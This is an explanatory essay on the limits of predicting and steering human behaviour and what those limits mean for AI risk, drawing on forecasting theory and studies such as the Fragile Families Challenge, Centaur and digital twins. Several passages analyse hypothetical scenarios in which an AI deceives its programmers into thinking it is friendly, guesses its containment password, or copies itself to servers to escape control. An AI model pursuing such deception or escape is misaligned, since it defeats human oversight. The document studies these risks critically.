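# How predictable human psychology is, and what the uncertainty means for AI risk planning

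## What predicting a person means, and why AI risk arguments depend on it

Human psychology is predictable to the extent that someone with enough information about people can tell in advance what they will believe, choose or do. Psychologists, pollsters, advertisers and insurers have all tried to do this, and their success varies greatly from task to task. An insurer can closely estimate the number of car accidents next year but has little idea which of its customers will have them. Predictability matters for artificial intelligence (AI) risk because, in several accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm, the system has few ways to act except through people. It would have to persuade someone to do something, and to plan on that it would need to know how people respond. Other accounts don't depend on persuasion. How seriously to take the first kind therefore depends partly on how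 predictable people are, which is still unsettled.

### Four tasks in one canteen

People who disagree about whether humans are predictable often have different prediction tasks in mind. For example, an office canteen might serve 400 people a day, about 30% of whom choose the soup. Maria eats there regularly.

Individual-level prediction means saying whether Maria will take the soup today. If the manager knows only the general rate, his best guess is that she will not, and making that guess for every diner would be right 70% of the time. To do better, he has to learn something about her.

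Group-level prediction, in this case forecasting how many bowls of soup the canteen will sell, is much easier. If each of the 400 diners had an independent 30% chance of choosing soup, the manager should expect to sell 120 bowls, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9. On about 95% of days, the count would fall between 102 and 138. He can order vegetables with confidence while knowing nothing about Maria, because his errors about individual diners mostly cancel out. This works only if the diners choose independently. When the first cold day of autumn makes many more of them want soup, the forecast misses by far more than 9 bowls.

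Now suppose the manager plans to let diners name their own price for the soup for the first time. Even if his records go back years, they cover only days with a fixed price, so to predict the response he needs either a theory of why people choose soup or an experiment. He could, for example, try the new rule at one of two counters and assign diners to the counters at random. The difference between the counters is the treatment effect, the average difference that an intervention makes compared with a control group. A treatment effect of five percentage points would mean 20 more bowls a day across the canteen, but the manager couldn't tell from it which diners would eat them.

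Steering a person requires more than prediction. It means choosing inputs so that the person ends up believing or doing something specified in advance. Suppose the manager wants Maria to take the soup on Thursday. He has to predict how she would respond to each of the things he might do, including some he has never done, and one of them has to work. He may be able to predict her choice without being able to change it. If Maria is allergic to fish, he can be almost certain that she will refuse the fish soup, and no wording on the menu will change that. He could also steer her without knowing anything about her, by serving nothing but the soup.

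People arguing about AI easily confuse these tasks. A system that forecasts an election well has shown that it can predict a group, which is weak evidence that it could change any given voter's mind.

### Scoring a prediction

Researchers commonly score predictions with the correlation coefficient, r. It equals 1 when predictions and outcomes rise together along a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when outcomes fall along a perfect straight line as predictions rise. The square of r is the share of variance explained, meaning the fraction of the differences between people that the predictor accounts for. Variance measures those differences as the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean.

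A planner usually wants to know how far off a prediction is likely to be. If a predictor has a correlation of r with the outcome, the best straight-line prediction has a typical error (strictly, the root-mean-square error) √(1 − r²) times as large as the error from guessing the average for everybody. Suppose the canteen's customers spend €30 a week on average, with a standard deviation of €10. Someone who guesses €30 for everybody will typically miss by €10.

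- At r = 0.2 the predictor explains 0.2², or 4%, of the variance. The typical error falls to √0.96 × €10, about €9.80, a cut of 2%.
- At r = 0.85 it explains 0.85², or 72%, of the variance. The typical error falls to √0.2775 × €10, about €5.27, a cut of 47%.

Even the second predictor leaves more than half of the original error, because the error doesn't halve until r reaches about 0.87.

A weak correlation can still be useful to someone who can choose their targets. If predicted and actual spending both follow a bell curve, the 1% of customers with the highest predictions will spend about €5 a week more than the average customer at r = 0.2, and about €23 more at r = 0.85. Similarly, a swindler looking for the most credulous person in a hundred would get some use out of a tool that predicts individuals poorly.

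Interpreting a score requires two more numbers, the baseline and the ceiling. The baseline is the score reached without the information being tested. Always guessing "no soup" is right 70% of the time, so a model that is right 75% of the time adds five percentage points. The ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, and researchers often estimate it by asking people the same question twice. If diners who rate each dish on a five-point scale repeat their own rating 80% of the time, a model that matches 60% of the ratings can correctly be described as 60% accurate or as reaching 75% of the ceiling, which sounds much better.

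The repeat-answer ceiling is also only approximate, and can be too low. If a diner gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always gives her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

### Three expectations

To say that people have turned out more predictable than expected, one needs to state the expectation. Those on record are far apart.

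B. F. Skinner (1904–90) made the boldest claim. He was an American experimental psychologist who studied operant conditioning, the process by which an action becomes more likely when a certain kind of consequence follows it. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) argued that societies had mostly controlled their members through punishment and threats, which lead people to escape from or attack whoever punishes them. In Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, published in September 1971, he held that Hitler's system was self-destructive because it ruled by punishment. Reward provokes neither escape nor attack. A government can take as much money from its citizens through a lottery as through a tax, and hardly anyone objects to the lottery. People had been slow to apply rewards because their effects tend to be delayed, but Skinner wrote that "techniques as powerful as the older aversive techniques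 are now available". He worried about a system of slavery designed so well that no slave would revolt. He quoted Rousseau's advice that a tutor should let the pupil feel in control while the pupil takes no step that the tutor has not foreseen, which requires the tutor to both predict and steer the pupil.

The selection in which Skinner calls the techniques available gives no timetable for a full science of control. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's page on *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* quotes him as writing that "what is needed is a technology of behavior", which suggests he thought the techniques existed but had not yet been combined into a working technology. In an undated interview on the website Writing Partners, he said that stimuli "at best, control probability of action". When the interviewer asked whether conditioning could produce a world without criminals, he replied that he had no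 idea whether it could be done. So he expected that designers of a whole environment could shift the odds of behaviour a long way, but he did not claim that they could foresee each act.

Skinner's book topped the *New York Times* bestseller list by 1972, according to the Association for Psychological Science, but the technology it proposed did not follow. A critic in The New York Review of Books had insisted on separating Skinner's speculations about people from his experiments on conditioning, and the gap between the two proved hard to close. One recent commentator judges that control over human behaviour never became much stronger than it was in 1971, and blames a shortage of data. In this view, an experimenter in a narrow laboratory setting can hold nearly everything fixed and repeat the trial, but a culture has vastly more possible states, and too few of them have occurred in history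 for anyone to work out general principles. The commentator concedes that this is largely assertion. It is still plausible, and it uncomfortably implies that Skinner's idea may have been sound and only lacked data.

The same commentator finds a precedent in the study of language. Skinner argued in 1957 that reinforcement explains speech. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky replied, in a review that became known as the start of behaviourism's decline, that reinforcement cannot explain how people produce sentences nobody has uttered before. Language models now produce new sentences after training on enormous amounts of text. The parallel is loose, because most of that training consists of predicting the next word, which only distantly resembles reinforcement. But it does show that an approach that fails for lack of data can later succeed with more.

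The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the second expectation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would let the system escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. Bostrom's standard for this skill is that the system must be very good at it compared with the people it is trying to influence. He gives no figure for how predictable those people are. Poor social skills in an early system would not reassure him much, because an AI that was good at AI research might build the skills it lacked. Writers on AI risk now use "superpersuasion" to mean an ability to persuade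 well beyond that of the most persuasive humans, though they disagree on how far beyond it must be.

The guide also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argues that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse. If so, a far larger mind might be only a little more persuasive than a clever salesman. This objection is separate from the theoretical question of computational limits on modelling a human being.

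Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, holds the third expectation. He discussed it in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes long conversations about careers and global problems. Wiblin summarised Caplan's doubts as the view that there is a limit to how much a machine can predict or manipulate, however intelligent it becomes. Wiblin agreed, but added that no one knows where the limits lie. Caplan was confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He held this view even after changing his mind about how well an AI could do in his economics exams. He had bet against an AI doing well in them, and he told Wiblin that his jaw dropped when GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, earned an A.

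In an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, Caplan defended libertarian free will, the view that a person really could do either of two things at a given moment. If he is right, even complete knowledge of someone would not be enough to predict all of their choices. But the claim about ten words does not depend on this view, because a determinist can also accept that no short message would work.

Bostrom and Caplan contradict each other less than they seem to. Caplan's example combines a very short message with an unwilling target and an act that almost everyone resists. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a psychologically normal person who listens to a heavily biased news source for a long time will find it very hard not to absorb the bias. Bostrom's AI has a period of covert preparation, and may only need some well-placed people to do ordinary things. Evidence that a chatbot moved average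 opinion on a tax by five points would not refute either man or prove Skinner right.

### From a model of people to harm

The argument from psychology to AI risk has four steps. A system models people, uses the model to choose inputs such as messages or offers, gets the recipients to act, and causes harm through their actions. For example, in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI endangers humanity, Caplan (2016) agreed that an AI with harmful goals would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly. To succeed, the AI would have to judge what reassures them and produce it. The programmers would then have to leave it running or widen its access, and it would have to be able to use that opportunity to do damage. Caplan disagreed with Yudkowsky about capability, because he saw no reason to find very rapid gains plausible.

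The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chain would hold 41% of the time. Tests of prediction provide evidence mainly about the first link, and persuasion experiments mainly about the second and third. The last link depends more on security and engineering than on human psychology.

Some plans, though, don't require a detailed model of the people involved. A system that sends out thousands of different messages and keeps the ones that work needs no model of its readers, just as an advertiser can compare two versions of a page without a theory of the customer. A system with money can hire people knowing only that people work for wages. Wiblin put to Caplan an argument from Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, that machines no smarter than humans could prevail through numbers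 alone, because software copies itself far faster than people raise children. Caplan was not worried as long as humans program the machines to serve human ends. Wiblin also asked whether AI systems would be able by 2035, if instructed, to break into servers around the world, copy themselves there and usually stay hidden for months, which might require no persuasion. Caplan said they would if nothing else changed, but that the same technology would strengthen the defences.

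## Theoretical arguments about the limits of modelling people

Wiblin told Caplan that nobody knows how far people can be predicted, but other writers have tried to derive the limits from computing, mathematics or the way people react to forecasts. If one of their arguments fully succeeded, risk planners could set aside every scenario that needs a detailed model of people, without waiting for experiments. Some companies would also have to change their plans. In *Predicting human behaviour*, the psychologist Tom Stafford quotes the start-up Simile, which says it is developing "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Stafford replies that the basic limits on predicting behaviour are the same whatever the method.

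### Computing cost and missing information

A computational physicist who writes about AI risk starts with an example from his own field. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but for most materials they cannot solve it exactly. Table salt has 28 electrons per unit. To describe them on a grid with ten points in each of three directions, a computer would have to store 10^(3 × 28), or 10^84, values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore approximate, but more accurate approximations can take far more computing time. On his rough figures, a quick method that takes one minute for 100 electrons takes two years for 10,000, while a better method takes 19,000 years. The quick method often gets the band gap, the property that sets the colour of an LED, wrong by a factor of two, and the better method is still off by 8% for diamond.

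The physicist thinks brains are even harder to model, because the modeller also lacks facts about the particular brain. In his test case, an employee of an AI company chats for a week with a new model, having set the password that keeps it off the internet. He asks whether the model could guess the password on its first try, given a month to compute and only the chat log. If the password has ten characters, each a digit or a letter in a single case, there are 36^10, or about 3.7 × 10^15, possibilities. With upper and lower case there are 62^10, or about 8.4 × 10^17. His own figure of roughly 10^14 is too low, and correcting it strengthens his argument.

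The model could do much better than a random guess by ranking passwords according to how often they appear in leaked databases, then revising the ranking after each message. If the employee turned out to be a native English speaker, passwords containing English words would move up. This is Bayesian updating, in which each possibility gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the evidence. But to learn anything about the password from, say, an irritated reply, the model has to estimate how likely the employee would have been to type that reply given each possible password, and that requires a model of the employee. Even if the employee's brain were only 100 billion on-off neurons, and the states of 99% of them were already known, the rest could be in any of 2^1,000,000,000 states, a number with about 300 million digits. The reply may also have depended on things outside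 the brain, such as the weather, a shouting boss or a car alarm the night before.

More computing cannot make up for missing information. Suppose a reasoner has the employee's chat log and learns from a note that his password is the name of his first cat, which his parents adopted from somebody else. If nothing in the log bears on the name, the best any reasoner can do is try common cat names.

The argument about how much computation is needed is weaker, because predicting a person doesn't require enumerating brain states, just as an engineer can predict how fast a room will warm up without tracking the air molecules. The physicist himself grants that humans model one another usefully with rough approximations. He also grants that a week of chat would probably reveal the writer's age, native language and education, but he expects rapidly diminishing returns after that.

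A password is also an unusually hard target, since only one string in a quadrillion is correct and a near miss is useless. Steering people usually requires less precision. Someone who wanted the employee to reveal the password could choose among many pretexts and would need only one that worked. Rough models are useful in the physicist's own field too. To find a new material, researchers run a quick simulation on thousands of candidates, discard perhaps 90%, run a better simulation on the rest and use a laboratory to make the few that remain. A persuader could screen messages in the same way and try the best ones on people. When the physicist worked through a hypothetical AI takeover, he guessed that it would be easy to compute how to pass for human in brief exchanges with a laboratory.

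*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) formalizes the argument about how much computation is needed. It treats persuasion as a search through a stock of facts for a set that would raise the listener's probability for some claim to a chosen threshold. With 40 facts, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, sets to consider. The problem is NP-complete, so a proposed set is quick to check, but nearly all computer scientists believe that no method finds a working set quickly in every case.

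This result concerns the worst case, and it applies to human persuaders as much as to machines. Good answers to hard search problems often take little computation to find. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is also impractical, but a fast method guarantees a route no more than 50% longer. If persuasive cases are hard to find but easy to recognise, a persuader who can search more has an advantage. The greater obstacle is again missing information, because the quick check works only if the persuader knows what probabilities the listener assigns.

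### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe, an entrepreneur trained in mathematics and neuroscience, and Smith, a philosopher, make a much more sweeping claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans in general, is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They argue that engineers could build AGI only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. In their view, nobody can construct such a model for a complex system such as the brain. They also apply the argument to persuasion. A runaway AI would at first have to persuade humans to help it with a series of complicated goals, and they think only an AGI could do that.

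They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can turn those laws into a usable model when so many causes interact. They give the n-body problem, which is to find a general formula for the paths of several bodies that attract one another, as an example of mathematical impossibility. But such an impossibility may matter little for prediction. Astronomers have no general formula for the solar system, but they can calculate eclipses centuries ahead by advancing the positions of the planets and moons in small steps. The errors grow with time, and over tens of millions of years the positions of the planets become unpredictable. A planner needs to know how far ahead an approximation of such a system holds and how precisely, which a proof that no exact solution exists does not establish.

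Landgrebe and Smith rule out models that are "synoptic and adequate", meaning good enough to build a machine that emulates intelligence. A model could fall far short of this and still be useful to an insurer or a swindler. They allow exceptions in biology, such as models of certain features of infectious diseases, and they praise AI's successes in translation and image recognition. Their claim that only an AGI could win people's help with a complicated plan therefore needs a separate defence, since human con artists win such help without a mathematical model of anyone. One section of the book is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", but millions of people now talk to such machines every day. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fluency is not mastery of language, but fluency may be enough to persuade people.

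Landgrebe and Smith's remarks about context are more useful. They cite *One Boy's Day* (1951), in which the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues took some 450 pages to record every setting that Raymond, a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town, passed through on 26 April 1949. Everything Raymond did depended on his setting, so a model of him would have to include his surroundings, which kept changing. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can collect a representative sample of human dialogue for training a neural network. If they are right about the sample, a model should do well in situations that resemble its training data and badly in others. This prediction is much weaker than a claim that modelling people is impossible, but experiments can test it. It also bears directly on whether psychology is tractable, meaning that people can be modelled accurately enough to steer them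 reliably in new situations.

### When people hear the forecast

Forecasting an eclipse does not affect it, but voters and investors may change their behaviour in response to a forecast. Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast of human affairs can still be correct when people react to it: Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and *The Predictability of Social Events* by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani.

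Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's vote share. Some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate's actual share is 0.3 + 0.4p. The candidate gets 46% if the pollster publishes 40%, and 54% if he publishes 60%. The forecast is correct only when p = 0.3 + 0.4p, so p = 0.5. A pollster who publishes 50% will be right, partly because publishing the forecast influences voters. Now suppose the candidate would have won 45% without a published forecast. Then a forecast of 45% is correct if the pollster keeps it private, but publishing it would produce a share of 48%.

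The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. On a graph of the actual share against the published one, the curve starts at or above 0% and ends at or below 100%, because a share can't fall outside that range. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal on which the two shares are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true. When voters rally to the underdog, the curve slopes downwards but still meets the diagonal. The 1954 papers used a general form of this reasoning, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices in several markets.

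The theorem proves that a self-fulfilling forecast exists but does not identify it. To find it, the pollster has to know how voters react to the forecast he publishes, p. If he believes that the candidate's share will be 0.35 + 0.4p but it is really 0.3 + 0.4p, he will publish 58% and the candidate will get 53%.

The theorem also fails for some individuals. Suppose that Maria, the canteen's regular customer, refuses the soup whenever the manager announces that she will take it, and takes it whenever he announces that she will refuse it. No announcement about her can be correct, because her response jumps from one choice to the other with nothing in between. A crowd of contrary customers is easier to forecast. If each diner avoids the soup once the announced demand passes a certain level, and that level varies from diner to diner, total demand falls smoothly as the announced figure rises.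 The manager can then publish a figure that comes true.

Maria's contrariness protects her less than it seems to. The manager can still predict her choice correctly if he keeps his forecast secret and she cannot work it out herself. He can also control her choice, since announcing that she won't take the soup makes her take it. Such reactions are a problem for pollsters and central banks, which publish their forecasts, but a manipulator has no reason to publish his. Suspicion is a bigger problem for him, because people who think someone is manipulating them may discount everything they hear, and he then has to predict how suspicious they will be.

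### How much room there is above human skill

Even if people can be modelled to some extent, machines might not do it much better than humans already do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think this applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to humans with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

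Their reason is that events are partly random, so even the best predictor will make some errors, which they call irreducible error. They think humans are already close to that limit in many areas. In slides for a talk about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three things that can limit human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster machine wins easily. In writing it is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is a lack of knowledge, which faster thinking alone does not supply. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. Other sceptics think persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, where skill soon stops helping. They argue that social life is noisy, that people resist hostile persuasion, and that salespeople succeed largely by finding the right audience and making many attempts.

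*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that humans are badly placed to judge how random the world is. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a fair warning against assuming that prediction can't improve beyond the point where human progress stalls. But protein structure was well suited to machine learning, because a protein's shape depends largely on its sequence and researchers had already worked out many thousands of examples from which a machine could learn. An election result, by contrast, depends partly on events that happen after the forecast.

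Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. One explanation is that the simple models were already near the limit. The blog leans about 70 to 30 against that explanation, and notes that the percentages measure root-mean-square error rather than wins and losses. Even a usable edge can look small on that measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI as approaching the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus by May 2026 but still far behind professional forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a rival benchmark counts a question about footballers' goals as a real-world event.

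A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, traces their prediction to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results about the limits of formal systems and programs. Such results resemble the case of Maria, because a program that can run its own predictor can do the opposite of whatever the predictor outputs. But this rules out perfect prediction by any human or machine, so it gives no reason why machines should stop at the human level.

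The prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interest, and it compares AI only with trained humans. Narayanan and Kapoor complain, with some justification, that many persuasion tests require no sacrifice from the subjects, or ask them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. But many harmful plans would not require anyone to act against their own interest as they see it. A technician who fills a paid order, for example, gains from it. Fraudsters and cult leaders also already talk people into ruin, so a machine that only equalled them, but could hold a million conversations at once, would be dangerous even if the prediction were correct.

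### The case for tractability

People who expect psychology to be tractable can argue from how much people have in common, without claiming that a machine could foresee everything a person does. A conjuror knows where an audience she has never met will look when she raises her right hand. Similarly, a system that has learned from the writing of millions of people has a fair model of a stranger before the conversation starts, and can correct it as the stranger replies. This is the best answer to the 300-million-digit count of brain states, since most of those states would make no difference to what the person does next. But what people have in common mainly explains what they do on average, and steering a particular person may depend on what is peculiar to him.

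People can also be manipulated through inconsistent preferences. Suppose Maria prefers soup to pasta, pasta to salad and salad to soup, and will always pay 50 cents to exchange a dish for one she prefers. She starts with soup and pays to swap it for salad, then the salad for pasta, and finally the pasta for soup. She is back where she started but €1.50 poorer, although nobody has lied to her or changed her tastes. Few people would repeat this cycle, but many have preferences that shift with the order or wording of the options, and someone who knows how they shift can exploit this by choosing the order. If Maria's choices vary at random, however, her inconsistency makes her harder to predict and gives a manipulator no pattern to exploit.

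Personal data might reveal such patterns. Most people leave a long record of their opinions and purchases online, and a persuader who has read it can tailor the message. A politician who could spend 15 minutes alone with each voter, mentioning only opinions the voter already held, would probably impress many of them. Meeting a million voters this way would take her more than 28 years without a break, but software can hold the conversations in parallel. However, like the canteen manager's sales records, personal data may be little help when the plan calls for a new situation.

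Feedback can make up for much of what the records lack. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576), so a system that asks good questions can start with little knowledge of a person. It can also try many people. If a message has a 1% chance of working on each recipient, and recipients respond independently, sending it to 300 people gives a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300).

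The computational physicist's answer is that experiments take time and each one risks detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads someone to raise the alarm with probability a, and otherwise has no consequence. The chance of a success before the first alarm is s/(s + a). With s at 1% and a at 0.1%, that chance is 91%. If a rises to 5%, the chance falls to 17%. Trial and error can replace foresight where failures do little harm to the attacker and nobody notices them, as in most advertising. If the targets are a few wary people who compare notes, the first attempt has to be good, which requires either luck or a model of those people.

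## Tests of predicting individual people

A persuader who gets only one attempt at a wary person needs a good model of that person, and several research groups have measured how good such models are. Some tried to predict how a teenager's life would turn out, others which option a volunteer would pick next in a laboratory game, and others how someone would answer a survey question. The published scores range from barely better than guessing to 88% of the maximum achievable. They differ partly because some behaviour is easier to predict and partly because the researchers scored predictions in different ways.

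### Six outcomes at age 15

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues used its data for a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Each of the 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a caregiver had lost a job, or a caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers kept the other families' outcomes secret and used them to score the predictions.

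The score was R², the share of variance explained among families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing the average for everybody scores about 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller.

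The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than the organisers' baseline, so most of this modest accuracy could be achieved with very little of the data. The baseline was a simple regression on four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

The same predictions could have looked impressive if they had been scored by the share that were correct. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of families in the training data had suffered an eviction, 21% had experienced a layoff, and 23% had a caregiver in job training. A model that never predicts an eviction is therefore right about 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

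The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The choice of technique would have mattered more if sophisticated methods had found patterns that simple ones missed. Nearly all the teams probably made large errors on the same families because the files lacked important information. But the teams also used the same few thousand examples, so they would all have missed any pattern too rare to learn from them.

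### Missing facts and failures of learning

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), starting from a standard way of splitting a prediction error into two parts.

Suppose two families have identical files, but one child has an average grade of 3.5 and the other 2.5. The best possible prediction for both is 3.0. It misses each child by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. No algorithm can do better with these files, because nothing in them tells the children apart. This is the irreducible error. Now suppose a model has seen too few such families and predicts 3.2 for both. Its squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49, and their mean is 0.29. The extra 0.04 is the learning error, and it equals the square of the 0.2 by which the model missed the best prediction. In general:

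mean squared error = irreducible error + learning error

The irreducible error is the average variance of outcomes among people with identical data. The learning error is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best predictions those data allow. A better algorithm or more training examples can reduce only the learning error, since reducing the irreducible error requires new information about the people.

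To find out what the files lacked, Lundberg and his colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study, using the teams' earlier predictions to help choose them. According to slides for the course *Studying Social Inequality with Data Science*, they interviewed 73 people, speaking separately to the young person and the main caregiver about the young person's life from birth to about 18. The researchers concluded that many life outcomes will stay hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. A file can lack the needed information because nobody asked the right question or because the answer was too coarse. The decisive event may also come after the last survey, as when a family member dies three years after the parents of a nine-year-old were interviewed.

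Interviews are useful for suggesting such causes but cannot show how much each contributes. Someone who already knows that a child did badly at school can nearly always find an event that seems to explain it, but other children may have done well after similar events.

Calling the error "irreducible" also overstates the case, since it is irreducible only for someone working from those particular files. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the challenge paper, holds that humans are already close to the limit of irreducible error in many areas. But the challenge's results cannot show where that limit would lie for a system that read a person's messages every day. The challenge also required predictions over six years, which leaves time for many chance events. Most persuaders need a far shorter horizon, because someone in a conversation only has to foresee the next few replies.

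### The next choice in an experiment

Laboratory experiments test predictions over seconds rather than longer periods. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in 2025 by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a language model tuned on psychology experiments. The training data contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including gambles, memory tests and slot machine games. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, starting with the instructions, followed by what the participant saw, chose and received on each trial.

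To build Centaur, the researchers started from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained a small set of additional weights. At each choice in a transcript, the model gives every option a probability, and training adjusts the added weights to raise the probability of the option the person took. The rest of the transcript serves only as context. For example, a participant who has won 8 points on the left slot machine and 2 on the right will probably play the left one again, but some people like to explore. Centaur's input includes the session so far, so it can pick up whether this participant tends to explore.

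The researchers tested Centaur on participants they had left out of the training. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually did. Centaur averaged 0.44 per response, against 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), and the specialised models gave it about 57% (e^−0.56). Centaur also generalised when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or used a kind of task that was missing from the training data.

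Critics doubt that Centaur gets these results by modelling how people think. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the description of the task from the transcripts and left the participants' earlier choices. Centaur still predicted well, which a model can do by learning that people repeat their choices. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had Centaur perform a memory task itself, and it recalled up to 256 digits, while people recall about seven. Centaur's results on altered and unfamiliar tasks are some evidence in its favour, because a habit memorised from one task should have helped less there. The objections are serious for anyone who wants a theory of the mind. A shortcut is enough for prediction as long as the next situation resembles the previous ones, but a planner who wants to try something new on a person can't rely on that resemblance.

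Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, tested whether a description of a person that fits one situation also fits another. They gave a language model a few trait scores for each player, such as 2 out of 5 for altruism and 4 out of 5 for risk aversion, and searched for the scores that made the model's choices most like the player's. Five traits with five levels each allow 3,125 possible profiles, but the best-fitting profiles for 1,734 people, who had each played at least five roles in classic economic games, fell into fewer than a dozen clusters.

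The researchers then fitted each person's profile with one game left out and used it to predict how that person would play the omitted game. They compared these predictions with those of machine-learning models trained on that game, and judged that the profiles matched almost all the players well. This is evidence for tractability, because a few numbers per person still predicted play when the rules and available actions changed. But economic games cover only a small part of human behavior, and where most people play alike, a profile can fit someone without capturing anything distinctive about them.

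### Digital twins

Surveys cover a wider range of behaviour. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four waves and released the answers as *Twin-2K-500* (2025). Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering in total. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and prices. Researchers can use the answers to make a digital twin of each person, which is a language model given data about a real person to answer as that person would.

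Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited members of this panel back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in Science Advances in 2026). The studies measured 164 outcomes, all specified in advance, such as willingness to share an article or likelihood of applying for a job. Some studies repeated known experiments, while others used new material that could not have been in any model's training data. For each participant, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the full record of earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, followed by the new survey. They then compared its answers with the participant's own.

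The researchers defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. A seven-point scale spans six points, so a twin that misses by 1.5 points on average has an accuracy of 0.75. The twins scored 0.748. To see what the personal data contributed, the researchers repeated the exercise with less information. The last column of the table converts each accuracy into points on a seven-point scale.

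| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 2.2 points |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 1.6 points |
| Model with 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 1.5 points |
| Model with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.5 points |
| The same people answering other questions twice | 0.817 | 1.1 points |

An accuracy of 75% is much less impressive given that random answers score 63%. People's consistency with their own earlier answers was 18.8 percentage points above random. The model closed 56% of that gap knowing nothing about the person, 62% with demographics, and 63% with demographics and hundreds of the person's other answers. These shares are rough because the retest used different questions. But the other answers added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy beyond demographics, which could easily be chance.

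Accuracy is high because most people give fairly typical answers. A model that uses only group-level knowledge to predict the typical answer to each question will rarely be far off for anyone. A model that never predicts an eviction also scores well, because most people aren't evicted.

Measuring correlation removes that credit. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people with higher answers than others had twins with higher answers than other twins. The average r was 0.197 for twins with the full record and 0.145 for those with only demographics, so the personal data helped to tell people apart. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. An r of 0.197 cuts the typical error by only 2%, but even such a weak predictor would be somewhat useful to a scammer choosing targets.

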